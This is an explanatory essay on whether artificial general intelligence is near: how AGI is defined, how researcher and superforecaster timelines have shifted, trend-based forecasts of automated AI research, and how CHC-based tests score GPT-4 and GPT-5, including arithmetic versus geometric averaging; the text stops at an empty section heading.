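# Is artificial general intelligence nearer than expected, and what do measures of capability leave out?

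## What do people mean when they say general intelligence is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across most or all kinds of mental work. Several companies say they intend to build one. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived, or might be about to arrive, with its new model Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* sets this claim against the history of the term. OpenAI's claim is hard to judge because people disagree about what would count as AGI and what it would mean for AGI to be near.

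### Models, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all these systems are built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by having it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. Musser notes that good guesses depend on considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To finish a sentence about the capital of Peru, for example, the model needs something in those numbers that links Peru to Lima. In a second phase of training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, or for solutions that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

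A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers place it in a loop with tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or a command to run a program, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next instruction. The loop continues until the job ends or someone stops it. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The software that gives the model its tasks, tools and own earlier notes during a test is called a harness.

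A score always reflects the harness as well as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, nevertheless advises testers to assess the whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then varies with the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

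### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. He meant AI that equals or exceeds the brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reproduces this definition in its briefing *AGI*. Gubrud argued that if advanced AI fully automated military production, a confrontation between roughly equal powers would become unstable, since neither could risk falling behind.

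The people who popularized the term did not know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) The phrase may have been a subtitle before it became the title, since the first page of Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) lists the forthcoming book as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

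Goertzel rejected the existing term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a chess machine as good as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel was not wholly happy with "artificial general intelligence" either. He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

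The book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were built. That description doesn't require them to outperform people. People have since come to expect more of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean a superhuman system, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

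### Four kinds of definition

Economic definitions are based on the work that a system could take over. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and in *Our principles* its chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the mission without defining the term. METR lists other definitions based only on effects, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or 10% growth in world output. The attraction of all these definitions is that someone could, in principle, measure whether they have been met. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that some things we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have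 no well-defined economic value. They add that a system might be able to do a job but never do it, for legal or social reasons, so a measure of actual economic effect would miss that ability.

Other definitions draw on psychology and describe general intelligence in terms of mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what share of the people the system beats in each faculty. Averaging the resulting cognitive profile into one number could hide a serious weakness in a single faculty, which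 Burnell and colleagues expect would leave the system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarises an earlier proposal by thirty-three authors that takes a well-educated adult as its standard.

Some definitions judge intelligence by how efficiently a system learns rather than by what it can already do. According to Aguilera Briones's summary, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Suppose two chess players are equally strong, but one needed a million games to get there and the other a thousand. On this view the second is more intelligent, at least at chess. Similarly, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet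 first.

Some definitions use a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Their example systems date from 2023, and they called their placement of these systems on the grid approximate.

| Level and performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
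|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None in 2023 |
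| 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None in 2023; the cell for artificial superintelligence |

From Level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. They give a general system the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. They judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

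The grid is imprecise. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark for it and left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. They thought the share should be very high, though probably not all. The generality axis is also crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) for offering only "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

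An invented example shows how far apart these definitions are. A system works unsupervised in offices, where it drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and answers customers better than most people who do these jobs for a living. In this example, such jobs make up most of the economy's paid work. The system remembers nothing from one day to the next, so its employers give it a file of notes each morning. It also needs thousands of rounds to learn a card game that a ten-year-old learns in an afternoon.

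This system is AGI by the economic definition but not by the one based on mental abilities, because its memory is near the bottom of the human range, however well it does elsewhere. It also falls short on learning efficiency, Chollet's standard, because of the card game. It beats the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, which suggests a rating of "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's grid. An examiner could refuse even that rating, since Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. If the system instead learned the card game in five rounds and forgot it overnight, it would look excellent by learning efficiency, but its memory would be as bad as before.

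Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a simplified claim, worded for the purpose, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only where task performance itself was the measure. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychological definition and learning efficiency, and was undecided under the economic definition for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the models have changed a good deal since, so the individual verdicts should not carry much weight. But the verdicts would still differ from one definition to another with better scoring, because the definitions measure different things.

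### Three senses of "nearer"

"Nearer", like "AGI", has no settled meaning. Someone who says that AGI is nearer than expected may mean that forecasters now predict an earlier date, that test scores have risen, or that fewer of the necessary parts are missing.

The forecast date for AGI moves when people who used to say 2045 now say 2035. If they still say 2045, the date is five years closer in 2025 than it was in 2020 only because time has passed. The forecast date can also move when no system has improved. Forecasters may learn that companies will spend far more on computing than they had assumed, or a new survey may use an easier definition of AGI than the last one.

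Scores can rise because models have become generally more capable, as people usually assume, but also because developers trained a model on very similar tasks, someone wrote a better harness, or the test questions leaked into the training text. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private to prevent such leaks. They also find large gaps in what existing benchmarks cover, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A system could therefore get close to full marks on the popular tests and still lack an ability that nobody had tested.

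A part is missing if AGI requires it and no current system has it. One common candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training has ended. If a small laboratory system showed how to achieve it, AGI would be nearer in this sense, even if that system scored badly on every well-known benchmark. But counting the missing parts requires a list of what AGI needs, and the four kinds of definition give different lists.

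Researchers disagree about what it will take to reach AGI, according to METR, and how closely dates, scores and parts move together depends on who is right. Some believe that a few more years of scaling (training with more computing power, data and parameters) will be enough, while others believe that it will take a fundamentally new approach. If scaling is enough, no part is missing, rising scores are straightforward progress, and forecast dates should follow them. If a new approach is needed, scores could climb for years before anyone takes the decisive step, and a forecaster could reasonably leave the date unchanged as they rose.

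### The question of foundations

Morris and colleagues' first principle is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. A system can qualify without being conscious and without thinking or understanding as people do. Burnell and colleagues follow the same rule and leave a system's propensities, such as risk-taking or alignment with human values, to separate study.

Those who make the argument about foundations start from what this rule leaves out. They claim that capability scores depend on assumptions about what general intelligence rests on, which the debate over dates and benchmarks does not examine. They disagree about what it rests on. Some focus on the concept. Aguilera Briones, for example, holds that nobody can settle whether AGI has arrived before settling what the term refers to and who has the authority to decide that. Others focus on understanding, and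 ask whether a system that produces correct answers grasps what those answers are about. Others focus on goals, and argue that a generally intelligent system must have aims of its own, beyond the tasks users give it. Those who focus on values add that it must be able to judge which aims are worth having.

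## Has the expected date moved closer?

Whether AGI is nearer than expected depends on whose expectation is used. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was probably three to five years away. If it arrived in 2029, it would match his forecast but come about thirty years earlier than the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of AI researchers predicted. Forecasters also set different targets, and many of their disagreements are about the target.

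### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach human level. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should also consider feasibility, not adoption, so the definition would be met even if the law kept people in jobs that machines could do. The target is demanding because "every task" includes the physical work that DeepMind's grid leaves out.

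The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from the project's publications and press reports on them. The third column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date | Years ahead at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
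| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(AI Impacts' own summary of the 2022 round gave the wait as 37 years, which makes the date 2059. Its later paper compares the 2023 result with 2060. Nothing here hangs on the difference.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait fell by seven years, but six years had passed, so the expected date moved only one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait fell by fourteen years and the date moved thirteen years earlier. In the 2024 round, the wait fell by another six years and the date moved five years earlier. Nearly all the movement in the series came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

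Some of the thirteen-year jump may reflect a change in who answered. In 2022 AI Impacts approached authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. This change can't explain the whole trend, because the date moved closer again in 2024, when AI Impacts still drew on six venues.

The 2024 figure predates every model released in 2025 and 2026, because AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting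 methods, notes that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Too many optimists would make the date too early, and too few company researchers would probably make it too late if they expect AGI sooner than academics do, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey by Müller and Bostrom that first appeared in 2016, found a median 50% date of around 2040 to 2050, so 2042 is not early by comparison. But that survey asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier than the AI Impacts target of doing every task better and more cheaply. Its respondents would presumably have given a later date for the harder target, so the expected date has probably moved closer since then, though perhaps by less than the 18 years it has moved since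 2022.

### Two wordings, two dates

In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked other participants about the "full automation of labour", the point at which unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast of a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

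The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. A nurse takes blood, lifts patients, notices when something is wrong and calms frightened relatives. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, the nurse's occupation would be automatable. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it 69 years later. Different views about AI between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap, since AI Impacts gives each participant a random subset of the questions.

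The survey's own researchers were puzzled by the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted their confusion in *AI Impacts Survey* and asked whether respondents really expected people to build AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for several generations. The gap persisted in the 2024 round, with expected dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and AI Impacts still couldn't fully explain it. Respondents may think of a "task" as something short and well specified, like a benchmark question, and of an "occupation" as everything a colleague deals with in a year.

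A change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, so 2047 deserves little weight as a date. The trend is more reliable, because AI Impacts kept its wording nearly constant between rounds. The date for occupations moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098, coming forward in the same rounds as the date for tasks. But in 2024, 2098 was still 74 years away. The surveys give decent evidence that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did, but much weaker evidence that they expect it soon.

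A 50% date also does not show how much probability respondents put on early arrival. In 2023 they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, provided that science continued undisrupted. They gave a 10% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2037.

### Panels and polls in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific, quantifiable predictions about AI and tracks their accuracy. Some participants are superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

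FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. AGI here means a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the date by which they would put the chance at 50% must be later.

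These dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though FRI's target leaves out physical work. The wording may again explain part of the difference, since FRI asks about occupations.

Superforecasters' expected date for AGI has also moved closer. In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT was released, they gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, 50% by 2081 and 75% by 2100. The 2026 median of 2047 isn't directly comparable with 2081, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Under that assumption, the 2022 median is the year by which they gave AGI a 37.5% chance, half of 75%. A straight line between their 2050 and 2081 answers puts that year at about 2068. The shift is therefore roughly twenty years, rather than the thirty-four between 2081 and 2047, and is approximate because the two exercises also defined AGI differently.

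An October 2026 poll points to a much earlier date. The publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. The running total passes half in the three-to-five-year band, around 2029 to 2031. But the sample was small, and matching one well-trained person at a wide range of tasks is much easier than beating everyone at all of them, so the poll doesn't show that the typical researcher moved from 2042 to 2030 in under two years.

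Scott Alexander's definition of AGI falls between these. *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives even odds that AI would take less than another ten years to actually do half of those jobs. Someone who dates AGI by employment figures might therefore put its arrival a decade later than Alexander does, while agreeing with him about the technology.

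### A forecast built from trends

The AI Futures Project calculates its dates from measured trends in AI performance. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce far more capable successors, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explained its dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. While the team was writing, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028 but kept 2027 as his most likely year. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year if it has a long tail of later dates. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

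AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) set out a more elaborate method that December. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters start with METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters estimate how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need and how much "effective compute" it would take to reach that horizon. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If computing power grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold.

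The result is sensitive to its assumptions, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best system has a horizon of 16 hours and an Automated Coder needs one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the milestone is 28 months away, but if it doubles every seven months, the milestone is just over four years away. If the true requirement is 16,000 hours, three more doublings are needed, which adds between one and two years. Nobody has observed an Automated Coder, so forecasters can't measure the horizon it needs and must use their judgement.

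The model then adds a feedback loop in which automated coding speeds up the development of better algorithms, so effective compute grows faster than it would with human programmers alone. Next the forecasters estimate when AI will match human "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret the results. Once AI has both skills, each generation helps to build the next, and progress may accelerate sharply. Because most of these quantities are uncertain, the model's output is a probability distribution over dates.

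In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Isshiki attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, but the AI Futures Project attributes it mainly to having become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

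Eleven months later the forecasters changed their minds on this point. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

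The AI Futures forecasters predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, had previously put his median at about 2030. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, a milestone closer to what most people mean by AGI. Both forecasts, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

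Doubling the pace of progress isn't enough by itself to move a date from 2030 to 2027. In November 2026, the start of 2030 was a little over three years away. At twice the pace, the same progress would take about a year and a half, until the middle of 2028. Lifland's earlier forecast probably included some acceleration already, so doubling the pace would bring the date forward by less than that. A 2027 date therefore requires the pace to keep rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop this, but that is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up.

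The evidence also comes from a single company. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that METR's overall estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace and applied to easily measured kinds of tasks. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders must largely take METR's word for it. Mowshowitz thinks rapid acceleration is likely but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also complains that many forecasters treated the report as new information when the companies had been describing the same trend for months.

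Others had changed their forecasts before the METR report. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he now thought full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) says he relied partly on striking results in mathematics and partly on TasteVal, a new test of research judgement. The test compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. It measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results, but not whether they could choose a problem worth studying.

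The AI Futures forecasters have moved their dates later and then earlier. They now expect the decisive steps several years sooner than they did in December 2025, but their dates have mostly returned to where they were in April 2025, when 2027 was already Kokotajlo's most likely year. The dates are not evidence independent of test scores, because the forecasters calculate them largely from those scores, and a flaw in the tests carries over into the dates.

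### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecast of AGI has clearly come true or failed, but narrower predictions have. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and when it would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat reported that the answers were 22 and 27 years, or 2045 and 2050.

In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. He added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the result stands, a milestone that researchers expected around 2050 was reached, or nearly reached, about 24 years early. However, a blog post is weak evidence for such a large claim,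 and because a human mathematician took part, one could reasonably say that AI has yet to solve such a problem alone.

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its recent pace. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

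Forecasts about work, by contrast, have often predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, yet hospitals still employ radiologists. Executives promised years ago that driverless cars would be everywhere, but in August 2025 Waymo had about 2,000 in commercial service in the United States. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September that had not happened across the industry.

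These examples are not a random sample, since people remember spectacular misses. Still, they suggest that forecasters have tended to expect high test scores too late and the automation of jobs too early. That makes it hard to correct AGI forecasts for past error, because the correction depends on how AGI is defined. The date should perhaps move earlier if the definition is based on what a system can do in a test, and later if it is based on the jobs a system takes over.

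### Whether the forecasts are worth anything

Some critics think all these dates are close to worthless. Forecasters learn from feedback, and nobody has had any on AGI forecasts. Those who do well on questions that resolve within a year may not do well on one that could take twenty. The framing effect adds to the doubt, because people with a settled view about when machines will do all human work shouldn't change it by 69 years when the question uses the word "occupation". Isshiki wrote that *AI 2027* had first struck him as close to fortune-telling, and that people recognise real turning points only in retrospect.

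The physicist David Deutsch objects more generally that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery without already having made it. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has yet had, no trend line can show when someone will have it. Public discussion is also biased toward early dates, because a prediction of AGI next year spreads much further than a prediction of AGI next century. People who rely on the dates they happen to hear will probably expect AGI too early.

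Deutsch's objection is strong only if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. If scaling is enough, extrapolation is a sensible way to estimate a date. Forecasts can't settle whether scaling is enough, because every forecaster has to assume an answer.

Defenders can also point out that people who refuse to forecast still have to plan. A government that prepares for AGI in 2050 has made a forecast, even if an unwritten one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is equally bad if it depends on having more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens that year. Governments can follow this advice without a precise date, as long as early and late arrival both have a substantial probability, which the spread of the forecasts supports.

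Short-term forecasts also have the advantage that people can check them sooner. Nobody will know before the 2040s whether 2042 was a good estimate, but by January 2028 it should be fairly clear whether a Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived. A miss would be hard to interpret if companies or governments had slowed development, because the AI Futures forecast assumes that they won't.

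## How close are AI systems when tested on human mental abilities?

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out what mental abilities people have and how to test them. Some AI researchers have used their work to find out which abilities AI systems still lack, which a forecast date doesn't show. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% on one such test, where 100% means AGI. What this score means depends on how the testers combine the results for each ability, and on whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines.

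### Ten abilities and two scores

Psychologists who study intelligence give many people many different tests and see which scores go together. People who know a lot of words usually know a lot of history too, while skill at mentally rotating shapes correlates more with skill at other spatial puzzles. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses these correlations to group the tests. Psychologists then infer that the tests in each group draw on a common ability.

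The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind a pattern). The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly.

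In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025) turned this theory into a test for machines. They defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult, took ten abilities from CHC, scored each out of ten and added up the scores.

General knowledge runs from common sense (such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete) to history and culture. Reading and writing include spelling and proofreading, and mathematics goes up to calculus. On-the-spot reasoning covers problems you can't solve by habit, such as planning a trip under awkward constraints or working out what another person knows. Working memory means holding information in mind while using it, for example to put a few nonsense words into alphabetical order.

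Two of the ten abilities involve long-term memory. Storage means keeping new information, such as the name of a person met yesterday. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up, and one sample question is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. The remaining abilities are visual processing, auditory processing and speed at simple tasks.

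| Ability | Parts, with the points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 2+2+2+2+0 = 8 | 2+2+2+2+1 = 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 0+2+3+1 = 6 | 1+3+3+3 = 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 2+1+0+1+0 = 4 | 2+2+2+2+2 = 10 |
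| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, knowing other minds 2, planning 1, adapting to feedback 1 | 0+0+0+0+0 = 0 | 2+2+2+1+0 = 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across senses 2 | 2+0+0+0 = 2 | 2+0+1+1 = 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 | 0+0+0 = 0 | 0+0+0 = 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4+0 = 4 | 4+0 = 4 |
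| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 2+2+0+0 = 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0+0+0+0+0 = 0 | 0+4+2+0+0 = 6 |
| Speed | Reading 1, writing 1, arithmetic 1, seven other kinds 1 each | 1+1+1+0 = 3 | 1+1+1+0 = 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

The scale stops at human level, so GPT-5 gets only one point each for reading and writing speed, although it does both much faster than people. It loses the other seven speed points, mostly on tasks with images, sounds or a mouse pointer. Full marks are also harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every part of the test. Many university graduates would presumably fall short.

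Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics.

The definition's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the results, gives scores for only these two models, so the 57% describes a system more than a year old. Some of its gaps were already closing when they published the score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (one of the thirty-three) and Hiscott (2025) go through these gaps one by one. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. But the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

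### How an average can hide a zero

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 57%. This kind of average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so GPT-5's 100% in mathematics and 0% in storing memories count the same as two scores of 50%.

The geometric mean penalizes low scores much more than the arithmetic mean does. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. If a new version of GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

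Neither average is obviously the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would have a severely limiting kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. However, a person who could no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury, but could still talk, reason and calculate, would get a geometric mean of zero, and few people would say that this person had no general intelligence.

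Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between them by using a whole family of averages:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far a strength may make up for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores weigh more heavily. The formula breaks down at exactly p = 0, where the geometric mean takes its place, and at p = −1 it gives the still stricter harmonic mean. Fourati draws the curve of Mₚ from p = −1 to p = 1 and takes its average height, which is the area under the curve divided by two:

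Coherence score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with ten equal scores has a flat curve, so its coherence score equals its ordinary average. GPT-5's curve falls steeply, from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost zero when p is negative. The 58% is Fourati's total, which is one point higher than the current one. GPT-5's coherence score is 24%, and GPT-4's is 7%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is actually zero. The 16% figure arises because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to stop the calculation from collapsing. Raising that floor to 1% changes GPT-5's coherence score from 24% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so their grading can't distinguish a system with 1% of human memory from one with a millionth, and the data provide no basis for choosing 24% over 36%.

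Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 better than 58% does. Versions of the model scored between 10% and 18% on this set of abstract puzzles. But percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, and harder puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's scores without making it any less general. The coherence score is useful for comparing how balanced two systems are, but it has no stronger basis than the 57% as a measure of the distance left to AGI.

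### The missing memory

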